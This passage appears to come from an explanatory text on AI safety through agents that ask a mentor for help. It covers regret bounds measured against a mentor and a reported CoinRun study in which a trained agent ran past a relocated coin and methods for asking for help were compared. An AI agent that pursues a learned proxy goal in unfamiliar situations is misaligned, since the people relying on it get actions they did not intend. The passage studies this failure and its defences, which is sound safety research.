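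Some earlier research avoided this difficulty by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from wherever it had ended up. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same place and each follows its own path. It proves that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also makes the average gap in reward shrink towards zero, again with questions in a shrinking share of steps. The total gap grows roughly as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), so with ten dimensions the average gap per step also shrinks extremely slowly.

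All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor thinks Gamble is safe, the agent will learn to choose it too, and its regret will be zero even when the plant explodes. The mentor still needs to learn about the danger from sources such as chemistry, tests on small reactors or accidents at other plants.

The agent must also recognize unfamiliar situations, and experiments suggest this is difficult. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a 2026 study by Czempin and colleagues that used the video game *CoinRun*. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at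 random. One of the two best methods asked when the agent had no strong preference for any action. The other had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it usually asked after the agent had played for a while without finding the coin. Plaut points out that this worked only because running to the wrong place in *CoinRun* does no harm. If the wrong place had been a cliff, the agent would have asked for help too late.
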